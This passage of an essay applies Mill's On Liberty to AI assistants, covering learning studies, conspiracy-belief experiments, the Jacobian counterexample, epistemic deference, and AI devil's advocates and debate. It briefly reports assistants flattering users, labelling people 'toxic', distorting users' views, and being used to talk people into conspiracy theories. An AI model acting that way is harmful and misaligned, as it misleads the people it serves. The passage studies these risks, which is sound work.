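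The evidence over longer periods is more limited. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares maths problems that students can easily hand to an AI with problems they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds that a student would answer the first kind correctly in a supervised test fell by 25% relative to the second. Nobody assigned students to use or avoid AI, so other changes over those years may have contributed. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), people who used ChatGPT or Google did better at first than people who used an electronic textbook, but the advantage had disappeared after three weeks.

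On average, though, the experiments favour AI. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) found that students who used a platform built for teaching scored 78% on a recall test three to seven days later, compared with 67% for those who read a textbook. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that all found language models tend to improve students' achievement. In one of them, the effects on independence were smaller and more fragile.

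So learning from an AI does not generally leave people with empty phrases. But most of these studies involved students who had a task to complete and often knew that a test was coming. Someone who reads only an assistant's verdict on the minimum wage has no task or test, and the assistant has already done the weighing that would have taught them the reasons.

### Beliefs that change and stay changed

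Experiments in which an AI argued with people provide stronger evidence against Mill's pessimism. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

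In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the published analysis had not applied the participant screening rules as the paper described. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that a reanalysis upheld the findings. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, contain 748 people from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. The drop is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

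*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human, which suggests that participants were not simply deferring to a machine they took to be neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and immediately after the conversation. The table shows the main results.

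| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conversation with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| First | The same, with the AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| First | The same, with replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| First | Conversation in which the AI persuaded without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |
| Second | Conversation with reasons and evidence | 14.6 points |
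| Second | One message with reasons and evidence | 11.8 points |
| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 points |

The version without facts is the closest to a bare verdict. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to empathy, and it changed their minds far less. The single message resembles a verdict given with reasons. It had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. People who distrusted AI changed their minds less than others, but they still lowered their ratings by about 11 points more than the control group. Participants mostly responded to the reasons, and their own accounts of what persuaded them support this.

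However, these participants were unusual in that they had just written down their evidence for a belief they held, and then met an opponent who took that evidence seriously. Mill recommended this experience. Someone who asks a neutral question about the minimum wage has no opinion to defend, and may pay less attention to the reasons given for a verdict.

A belief can also last without being alive, like those Mill's Christians kept all their lives. If a person rates a conspiracy theory at 60 instead of 80 two months after a conversation, the new opinion has lasted, but the rating doesn't show whether they can still explain why they changed their mind.

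A change of mind also doesn't show that people have weighed the arguments well. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The AI could also talk people into believing the theory. These people had heard reasons, but they evidently didn't know the objections well enough to resist. The researchers had to follow up with a second conversation in which another AI rebutted the false claims.

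### What recall and essays can show

Recall tests are better at detecting dead belief than living belief. A person who can't remember any reason for an opinion can't defend it, so the programming students who forgot their own code had lost something Mill cared about. But someone can learn a reason by rote. A student who correctly ticks "studies found no link" on a test may have no answer when a friend describes a child who changed soon after a vaccination.

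Essays reveal more, because the writer has to connect one claim with another. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had to analyse, make comparisons and support their points with evidence. But graders also gave marks for style and organisation, and nobody challenged the students' arguments. Mill's standard is whether a person can answer an opponent, and a well-organised essay on carbon capture can leave out every objection to the technology.

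None of this measures whether a belief affects conduct, which was Mill's test of whether it had lost its meaning. The conspiracy experiments come somewhat closer, because the conversations in the 2024 paper changed what people said they intended to do, such as whether to join a protest connected with the theory. But people can state an intention without acting on it, and Mill's Christians would no doubt have said they intended to love their neighbours.

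A better sign is whether people apply what they have learned to a new case. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations about recent events, including the assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average, and a month later the researchers asked about other conspiracies, including one about a church shooting that had happened since. Participants whose belief in a Kirk conspiracy had fallen after the conversation tended to hold weaker conspiracy beliefs then. A phrase learned by rote would not have this effect. But part of the evidence is a correlation, and people who are easily talked out of one conspiracy theory may also be slower to believe the next.

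To test the dead-dogma argument directly, researchers would give participants a bare verdict on a disputed question, a verdict with arguments, or a survey of the competing views. Some weeks later, participants would explain their own view, answer an unfamiliar objection, and apply the view to a new case. The test would also need a group that received no answer, because dead belief may not come from AI. In the experiment on blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing, students without AI also forgot much of what they had learned within a week, and Mill thought dead belief was normal among educated people long before AI existed.

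### Mathematics without an opponent

Mill allowed one exception to his argument, for mathematics. Nobody disputes the theorems of geometry, yet students don't hold them as dead dogma, because they learn the demonstrations as well as the results. Mill agreed that this is enough in a subject where there are "no objections, and no answers to objections". He assumed that a person who has followed the demonstration understands the truth, but AI has now produced mathematical results that people could check before they understood them.

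The Jacobian conjecture was a long-standing problem about maps that turn one set of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. Mathematicians use the slopes of these formulas to calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. Where it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they start, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

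On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that this is false for maps of three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, record that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Its three formulas fit on three lines:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

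v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so by the conjecture no two points should share a destination. But if x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, then u is −1/4 and both v and w are 0. Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, which gives

u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

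The two points and a third all land in the same place. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this in a few minutes. Calculating the determinant takes longer but is routine for a mathematician. Computer checks of the result appeared the day it was announced.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote about the example the next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He noted that it is extremely quick to check but in this form looks like a "massive miracle". One would expect the determinant of formulas this complicated to contain more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point. All of them cancel, even though the formulas have far fewer adjustable coefficients. Checking the calculation confirms that the terms cancel but doesn't show why.

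Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to leave as few unexplained coincidences as possible. The map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Take (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). Any of the three factors could have been the linear one, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. But if we know that the linear factor was t − 1, we can still identify it after all three factors change very slightly, because it stays close to t − 1. Pairs near the original one therefore all give different products. So the map sends nearby points to different places, even though it sends some distant ones to the same place.

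The polynomials in this description have too many coefficients for a map of three variables, so the construction needs two more conditions to cut them down. The hard part is showing that what remains is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. The equivalence holds only for a particular kind of choice. Tao proves it by calculation and writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this step. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen take another approach and show that a few simple properties explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but they leave the coefficients as an open problem.

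Mill's exception therefore needs a qualification, because his standard of reasons, objections and replies leaves out one kind of understanding. A person who has checked the arithmetic and the determinant has the full demonstration and can answer any objector, since nothing remains to be said on the other side. By Mill's standard, they know that the conjecture is false. Yet they may have no idea why the three points collide, and so little idea of where to look for another example.

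Tao gained this understanding without anyone defending the conjecture. He reworked the example until most of it stopped looking like luck, using an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. At least in mathematics, then, people can make a truth a living one by working on it without an opponent. Someone who learns only that the Jacobian conjecture is false hasn't done that work, and holds the result as Mill's Christians held their maxims.

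## When is it reasonable to take an AI's answer on trust?

Nobody can work through every belief as Tao worked through the Jacobian counterexample. Most people who know that the Earth orbits the Sun learned it from a teacher or a book and could not prove it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on people who know more.

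Philosophers use "deference" to mean believing something because a source one judges more reliable says so. If deferring to doctors and scientists is rational, deferring to an assistant that knows more than its user may be rational too. Someone who takes the assistant's word on the minimum wage would then be no more at fault than a patient who takes a doctor's word on a diagnosis. This is a serious objection to using Mill's arguments against AI verdicts, and Mill raised a version of it himself.

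### The "enemy of free discussion"

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines an "enemy of free discussion" who argues that ordinary people don't need to know everything philosophers and theologians can say for or against their opinions, as long as somebody can answer the objections. On this view, people who have learned the obvious grounds of a belief can trust authority for the rest, since they know they lack the knowledge and talent to resolve every difficulty themselves.

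Mill concedes to this view "the utmost that can be claimed for it" and argues that free discussion is still necessary. People who trust experts rely on them to have answered the objections properly. But experts cannot answer an objection that nobody is allowed to state, and nobody can tell whether an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to show that it isn't. So the experts, at least, must know the difficulties "in their most puzzling form".

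Mill compares this with the practice of the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them but seldom gave laypeople permission. He thinks this gave the clergy a better education than the laity but no more freedom, because the Church had already decided what both must believe. He argues that Protestant countries could not copy the arrangement, because Protestants hold, at least in theory, that each person is responsible for choosing a religion and cannot pass that responsibility to a teacher. In practice, anything the educated could read would also reach everyone else.

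Mill's reply strongly supports free debate among experts, but gives much weaker support to everyone joining in. The point about responsibility will persuade only people who already accept it, and the point about books is about what a censor can do in practice. Neither shows that a parent who can't answer a sceptic is unreasonable to trust vaccine researchers. The parent lacks what Mill calls knowledge, but can still have "a rational assurance" that other people have dealt with the objections.

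The same goes for a parent who gets the researchers' conclusion from an assistant. But this defence depends on some people having faced the objections, so it would fail if the experts started taking the assistant's word too. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* raises a related worry about using AI against misinformation, which is overconfidence in fallible authorities, whether AIs or the experts who guide them. It proposes a decentralised, "Millian" approach in which AI supports argument between people.

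### Mill on authority in 1831

Mill had been much more willing to defer to authority in his twenties. In "The Spirit of the Age", a series of newspaper articles from 1831, he argued that most people have too little leisure and training to study moral and social questions thoroughly. He thought they would see by their own reason that they should "fall back upon the authority of still more cultivated minds". They already did this in astronomy, where the experts agreed, but could not do so in morals and politics, because "the divisions among the instructed nullify their authority". Mill regarded such disagreement as the mark of an age of transition, and he looked forward to the end of that age.

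Mill's 1831 articles suggest checking whether the people who have studied a question agree, a test that a layperson can apply without understanding the subject. The later *On Liberty* does not include this test, but it adds that agreement is good evidence only if those people were free to disagree. Vaccine researchers meet both conditions on the MMR vaccine, but economists disagree about the minimum wage. Agreement among several AI assistants is a poor substitute for agreement among experts because models tend to make the same mistakes.

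The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked *On Liberty* in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He argued that people can be rationally sure of something even when others are not free to contradict it. Someone looking at a bridge can be sure it exists, whatever the law allows others to say about it. Stephen also thought Mill had described a small minority. He argued that most people hold opinions because those opinions suit their temper and wishes, and that unlimited discussion leaves many of them generally sceptical.

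The point about the senses matters little here, since few people ask an assistant about things they can see for themselves. The point about scepticism matters more. A survey answer that gave the case for and against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism could leave a worried parent thinking that nobody knows, when a verdict would have given them the truth. But Stephen's low opinion of human reasoning is also a reason to doubt that people will choose their authorities well. If they believe what suits them, they will trust an assistant most when it agrees with them, which a sycophantic assistant usually does.

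### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A user who has good reason to think that an assistant is more reliable than they are still has to decide what to do with their own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement should replace those reasons. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she adapted this view from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and that it has met with criticism.

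In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the debate to AI. He calls the replacement view "AI Preemptionism" and sets out the main argument for it, which is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, mixing your own judgement into its answers will tend to make them worse.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a user answers them correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 320, with the AI right on 285 and the user right on 35.

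| What the user does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Relies on their own judgement | 700 |
| Always follows the AI | 950 |
| Overrules the AI in half of their disagreements, chosen at random | 825 |
| Overrules the AI 40 times and is right in 30 of them | 970 |

Lange rejects the replacement view for three reasons. An authority may have missed something the user knows, and people may wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered it. Someone who has learned to trust a bad authority has no basis for questioning it if they have set aside all their own reasons. And someone who has abandoned their own grounds is left with none if the system gives a conclusion without grounds. This last reason applies less to today's assistants than to the diagnostic systems Lange often has in mind, because an assistant will explain its answer if asked. However, its explanation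 may not show how it reached the answer.

He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's answer is one reason, often a weighty one, to set alongside the user's own. In practice, he thinks, people should defer to a system that has earned authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
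- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these holds, Lange's user accepts the AI's answer just as Zagzebski's would, but the two should differ in how confident they are. In the example, the AI is right 89% of the time when it disagrees with the user and 98% of the time when it agrees, so a user who weighs both opinions will be less confident after a disagreement. Lange's user also keeps their own reasons in mind and can act on them when something seems wrong.

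Whether that is an advantage depends on how well people choose when to overrule the AI, as the last two rows of the table show, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI alone outperformed people, combining them tended to lower performance. But most of those people knew nothing relevant that the AI didn't, so if they had followed Lange's fourth condition, they would seldom have overruled it.

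### Can a machine be an authority?

Some philosophers think these questions are premature because an AI cannot be an authority on anything. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands far more about a subject than a novice. Knowing requires believing, and these philosophers say language models have no beliefs.

Rico Hauswald defends the idea of artificial authorities in a 2025 article, which *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) summarises and criticises. Hauswald observes that people relate to a language model much as a novice relates to a human authority. He prefers to revise the standard view that authorities must have beliefs, rather than deny that models are authorities or grant them beliefs. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough for the user to believe what they suggest. The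 outputs deserve this if they reliably match the truth, whether or not the model believes anything.

Mizrahi objects that language models do not deserve the respect people owe to an authority if they cannot take responsibility for what they produce, or if they are "bullshit machines", which produce text without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. It is a fair question, since people sensibly believe a thermometer's readings even though it has no concern for the truth either.

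The objection about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Sparrow argues in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A doctor who gives careless advice can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful and her patients a reason to trust her. If nobody accepts responsibility for an assistant's verdict on the minimum wage, users lack that reason to trust it, though the assistant's record may give them another.

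Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI can have genuine expertise but accept that a person who uses one properly can form a "hybrid" expert with it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar critic by arguing that an AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert.

Users need to know whether an AI is reliable on the question they have asked. Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities, because a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when it goes wrong. Narrow systems that read medical scans come closest. A general assistant may answer questions about vaccines, wages and assisted dying in the same tone, though its reliability on one topic is little guide to its reliability on another.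 Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, compares the ways people judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. A person who is bluffing may hesitate or get the jargon wrong, but a chatbot can write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

Accuracy has improved quickly since Lange wrote, but accuracy meets only one of his requirements. Marchal and colleagues also want trust to rest on more than competence. They also require that people be able to show that the AI is wrong, and that the AI behave as a conscientious inquirer would. The first of these is close to Mill's condition that the means of correction stay at hand.

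### Moral questions

Many philosophers are happy to defer to others on questions of fact but uneasy about deferring on moral ones. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong. This seems odd, though asking the same friend for the time of a train would seem ordinary.

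Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to apply the reasons to a similar case, such as eating fish. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others, and that they cannot get it just by taking someone's word.

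David Enoch replies, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), that refusing to defer can be selfish. He describes someone who tends to support wars at first and later decides that they were unjustified, and whose friend judges them correctly from the start. When the next war approaches, this person should adopt the friend's view. Thinking it through alone would be better for his own understanding, but it would raise the risk that he supports killing people in an unjust war.

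Enoch's argument is sound when there is a track record to rely on, but an AI's record on moral questions is hard to establish. Researchers can count how often a model solves physics problems correctly, but there is no agreed list of right answers about assisted dying. A user can check only how often the assistant agrees with their current or later views. The main argument for letting an AI's judgement replace one's own therefore gives little reason to do so on moral questions. An assistant can still help by pointing out a consideration the user has missed, which they can then judge for themselves.

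In 1831 Mill specifically recommended deferring to people who had studied moral and social philosophy. In 1859 he still treated morals and politics as harder than science because they are "infinitely more complicated", but unlike Hills, he did not suggest that deferring about them was a different kind of mistake.

### How far do people follow AI advice?

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's picture of reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

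The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But at a rate of one in a thousand, 100 million conversations would contain 100,000 such cases. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. Some users asked the assistant to write their romantic messages word for word and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users asked the assistant to judge people they knew, and it called those people "toxic" or "narcissistic".

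Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk higher than conversations in general, which is a problem for developers who train models on users' approval. Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted with feedback, although the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

These figures measure the potential for harm, not how often people defer, because Sharma and colleagues could seldom see what users went on to believe or do. They stress that deference is not harmful in itself. Someone who accepts a correct answer about the MMR vaccine would not count as a case. The study is more informative about moral questions, where it found some people letting AI make the judgements that Hills thinks they should make themselves.

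In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly. Even people who could have judged for themselves often followed wrong suggestions, so a layperson has little protection against them.

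In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for each side on different occasions. Their answers shifted towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Many did not notice that they had deferred, since about 80% said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

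In a later experiment, the same researchers found that people followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which the AI changed far fewer minds when it gave no facts. The difference may be that believers in a conspiracy theory had an opinion to defend, while people facing a dilemma were glad of any way to resolve it. If so, an answer without reasons has the most influence on users who have not made up their minds.

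People also make the opposite mistake of relying too little on AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, barely above the 74% for those who could not, although GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

### When the experts' answers were wrong

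Mill's examples of valuable dissent are all people, such as Socrates, whom the majority wrongly overruled. An AI can now be wrongly overruled too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and the specialists supplied their own solutions for marking.

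The best system, GPT-6 Astra, seemed at first to have made several mistakes. When the researchers reviewed these cases with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case. With web access, its final score was 49 out of 50.

A reader who had trusted the experts whenever they disagreed with Astra would therefore have been wrong in all but one of those disagreements. The researchers found the experts' mistakes because they treated the AI's answer as an objection worth checking, which is how Mill thought experts should treat a dissenter. If the researchers had simply marked the answer wrong, the experts would have kept their errors and Astra would have had a worse reputation than it deserved.

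The case does not support trusting Astra's answers without checking them. Without web access, it failed on three more problems and wrongly called two of them impossible, so someone who trusted it would have given up on problems that can be solved. The researchers also had the most reason to recheck answers where Astra and a specialist disagreed, so they could have missed an error that both made.

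Physics also differs from most disputed questions, including the one about the minimum wage, because when Astra and a specialist disagreed, someone could settle the matter by redoing the calculation.

This kind of checking requires skilled people. Chandra and colleagues point out that some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers, and that supervisors should now set them only as exercises. Lange similarly worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill to notice a mistake. Mill's reply to the enemy of free discussion depends on there being people who know the objections thoroughly, and young researchers gain that knowledge partly by working on problems that an AI can now solve for under three dollars.

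### Vaccines, wages and assisted dying

It is reasonable for a user to take an assistant's word that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers agree that it doesn't, anyone is free to challenge them, and the answer doesn't depend on a choice between values. The case is harder for Americans, because Lange would have them reconsider when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and their own public health agency now disagrees on its website. Counting the authorities on each side won't settle the matter, but a user with no medical training can still ask what new study led the agency to change its position. The government's own research has found no link.

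Economists have no agreed opinion on the minimum wage for an assistant to pass on. A user can reasonably rely on it to report what economists have found and where they disagree, especially if it names studies the user can look up. Its own verdict deserves less weight, and no more confidence than the split among economists allows. Some users also have information that the assistant lacks. A restaurant owner who knows that every competitor in town has already cut its opening hours has reason to doubt, at least for that town, a general verdict that moderate rises do little harm.

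A well-sourced answer about assisted dying can deserve trust on the facts, such as how many patients use the law where one exists. But how to weigh a patient's own choice against the danger that patients will be pressured is a moral judgement. If Hills is right, a voter who takes that judgement from an assistant could not justify their vote to someone the law would affect. If Enoch is right, taking it could be justified, but only from a source with a record of judging such questions well, and no one has yet shown that any assistant has such a record.

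## Can an AI supply the opposition Mill wanted?

A voter who does not want to take an AI assistant's view of assisted dying on trust can ask it for the opposing case. It will produce one within seconds and answer questions about it for as long as the voter likes, which no teacher in Mill's time could have done on every subject and at any hour. But it argues that side only because someone asked it to, and Mill had doubts about such opponents.

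### Contrivances and believers

In *On Liberty*, Mill says that when a truth has no opponents left, teachers should find a way to make its difficulties as vivid to learners as if they came from "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion". He gives two older examples. Socrates questioned people who had adopted common opinions until they realised that they had no definite idea of what those opinions meant. In the disputations of medieval schools, pupils had to defend their own opinion and refute the opposite one, which required understanding both. Mill thought that nothing in the education of his own day replaced either method.

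Mill also approved of the devil's advocate, someone who argues a position they do not hold to test the opposite one. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official argued against each candidate for sainthood. Mill pointed out that even "the most intolerant of churches" listened to this official patiently. If an important truth has no opponents, he wrote, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise.

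Yet in the same passage Mill seems to rule this out. He says it is not enough for people to hear opposing arguments from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. They must hear the arguments from "persons who actually believe them". A devil's advocate might not believe what he argues, and a language model can argue either side of almost any question without necessarily believing either.

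The two pieces of advice are consistent if Mill meant that sincere opponents are best and that people should invent opponents only when there are no real ones. On this reading, an AI opponent is second best for debating the minimum wage, because plenty of economists sincerely hold each view. But few people who ask an assistant about the subject have an economist to talk to.

Mill says believers "do their very utmost" for their arguments, so the listener hears the most persuasive version. If that is his only reason for wanting believers, an AI that argues as well as they do would be enough. But Mill adds that a teacher's version does not bring the arguments into "real contact" with the listener's mind. This suggests that the same words could affect people differently depending on who says them, which psychologists can test.

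### Does the opponent have to mean it?

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal-injury claim by computer. Participants thought they were reading one another's arguments, but the researchers had written them all in advance. All the participants favoured low compensation. In some groups, everyone else appeared to agree. In others, one member appeared to argue for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and her arguments were the same in both cases.

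Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting their own position. The devil's advocate exercise seems to have helped participants convince themselves that they had been right.

In the second experiment, from *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tried to make the role-play more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then suggested solutions. An accomplice typed the same dissenting script every time. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her script, or knew that she agreed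 with it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones.

The hardest result to explain is the one for the devil's advocate who agreed with her script. She believed what she was saying, everyone knew it, and she used the sincere dissenter's exact words. The only difference was that someone had asked her to say them. So Mill's first reason for wanting believers, that they argue better, cannot explain the result. Nemeth suggests that people think differently when they know somebody is playing a part, since they cannot persuade a role-player to change her position. If so, an assistant that argues the other side on request has the same problem, however good its arguments are.

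These experiments counted thoughts and solutions, but did not test whether people reached the truth or could answer an opponent, which mattered more to Mill. Later studies used other measures, and their findings were more complicated. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to stick with a losing course of action when their members really disagreed and they also had a devil's advocate. Role-play may therefore help people who already disagree, even if it cannot replace disagreement.

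The Church has tried sincere opposition. According to Spirituality & Health, it created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 and abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

Nemeth does accept one substitute for a sincere opponent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment company whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then have to defend the memo when others question it. She says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent", because people who seriously suppose they are wrong begin to see the disadvantages of their choice. An assistant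 could support this kind of exercise by asking users to write the case against their own opinion and then questioning them about that case. Users would do most of the arguing, as pupils did in the medieval disputations.

### AI devil's advocates in groups

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, every participant saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else in the group had. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. The task is a small version of the case Mill thought more common, in which each party has part of the truth.

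In 92 of the 138 groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate if people agreed quickly without considering alternatives. It did not know how the candidates compared. All three members chose the best candidate in 52 of these groups (57%) and in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%).

The AI clearly helped, but perhaps not because it played devil's advocate. Nearly every participant in the AI groups saw a summary and most also saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The AI also made groups more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so some of the improvement may have come from helping people agree. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether this kind of help works when there is no correct answer, as may be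 the case when a group discusses assisted dying.

An AI devil's advocate had less influence when one side had more power. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of four. Three played senior colleagues, and one played a junior who preferred a different option. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. In one version, an AI regularly posted arguments against the majority's view. In another, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

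Juniors were more satisfied with the discussion when the AI posted only its own counterarguments, although the groups' decisions stayed largely the same. The private channel backfired, because juniors who had it felt less safe speaking up and more excluded than juniors without any AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

Some of the messages this senior ignored may have contained a colleague's sincere opinion. That fits Nemeth's finding that the same argument has less effect when listeners don't think anyone means it. But timing or tone could also explain why the senior ignored them. The AI posted only every eight turns, so a junior's point could arrive late, and one junior complained that the AI had expressed an idea too formally.

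People do not always ignore an AI that disagrees with them. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, the AI made many believers less sure, but it was answering reasons they had just given, and no colleagues were present to take their side. An AI is probably easier to ignore in a group where most people already agree.

### Two debaters or one adviser

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers are studying the method mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. It also suits Mill's purpose, because each answer has an advocate that can reply to the other.

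Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants first judged whether a claim was true. They then discussed it for three rounds, either with two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or with one copy arguing for a randomly chosen side, and judged it again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

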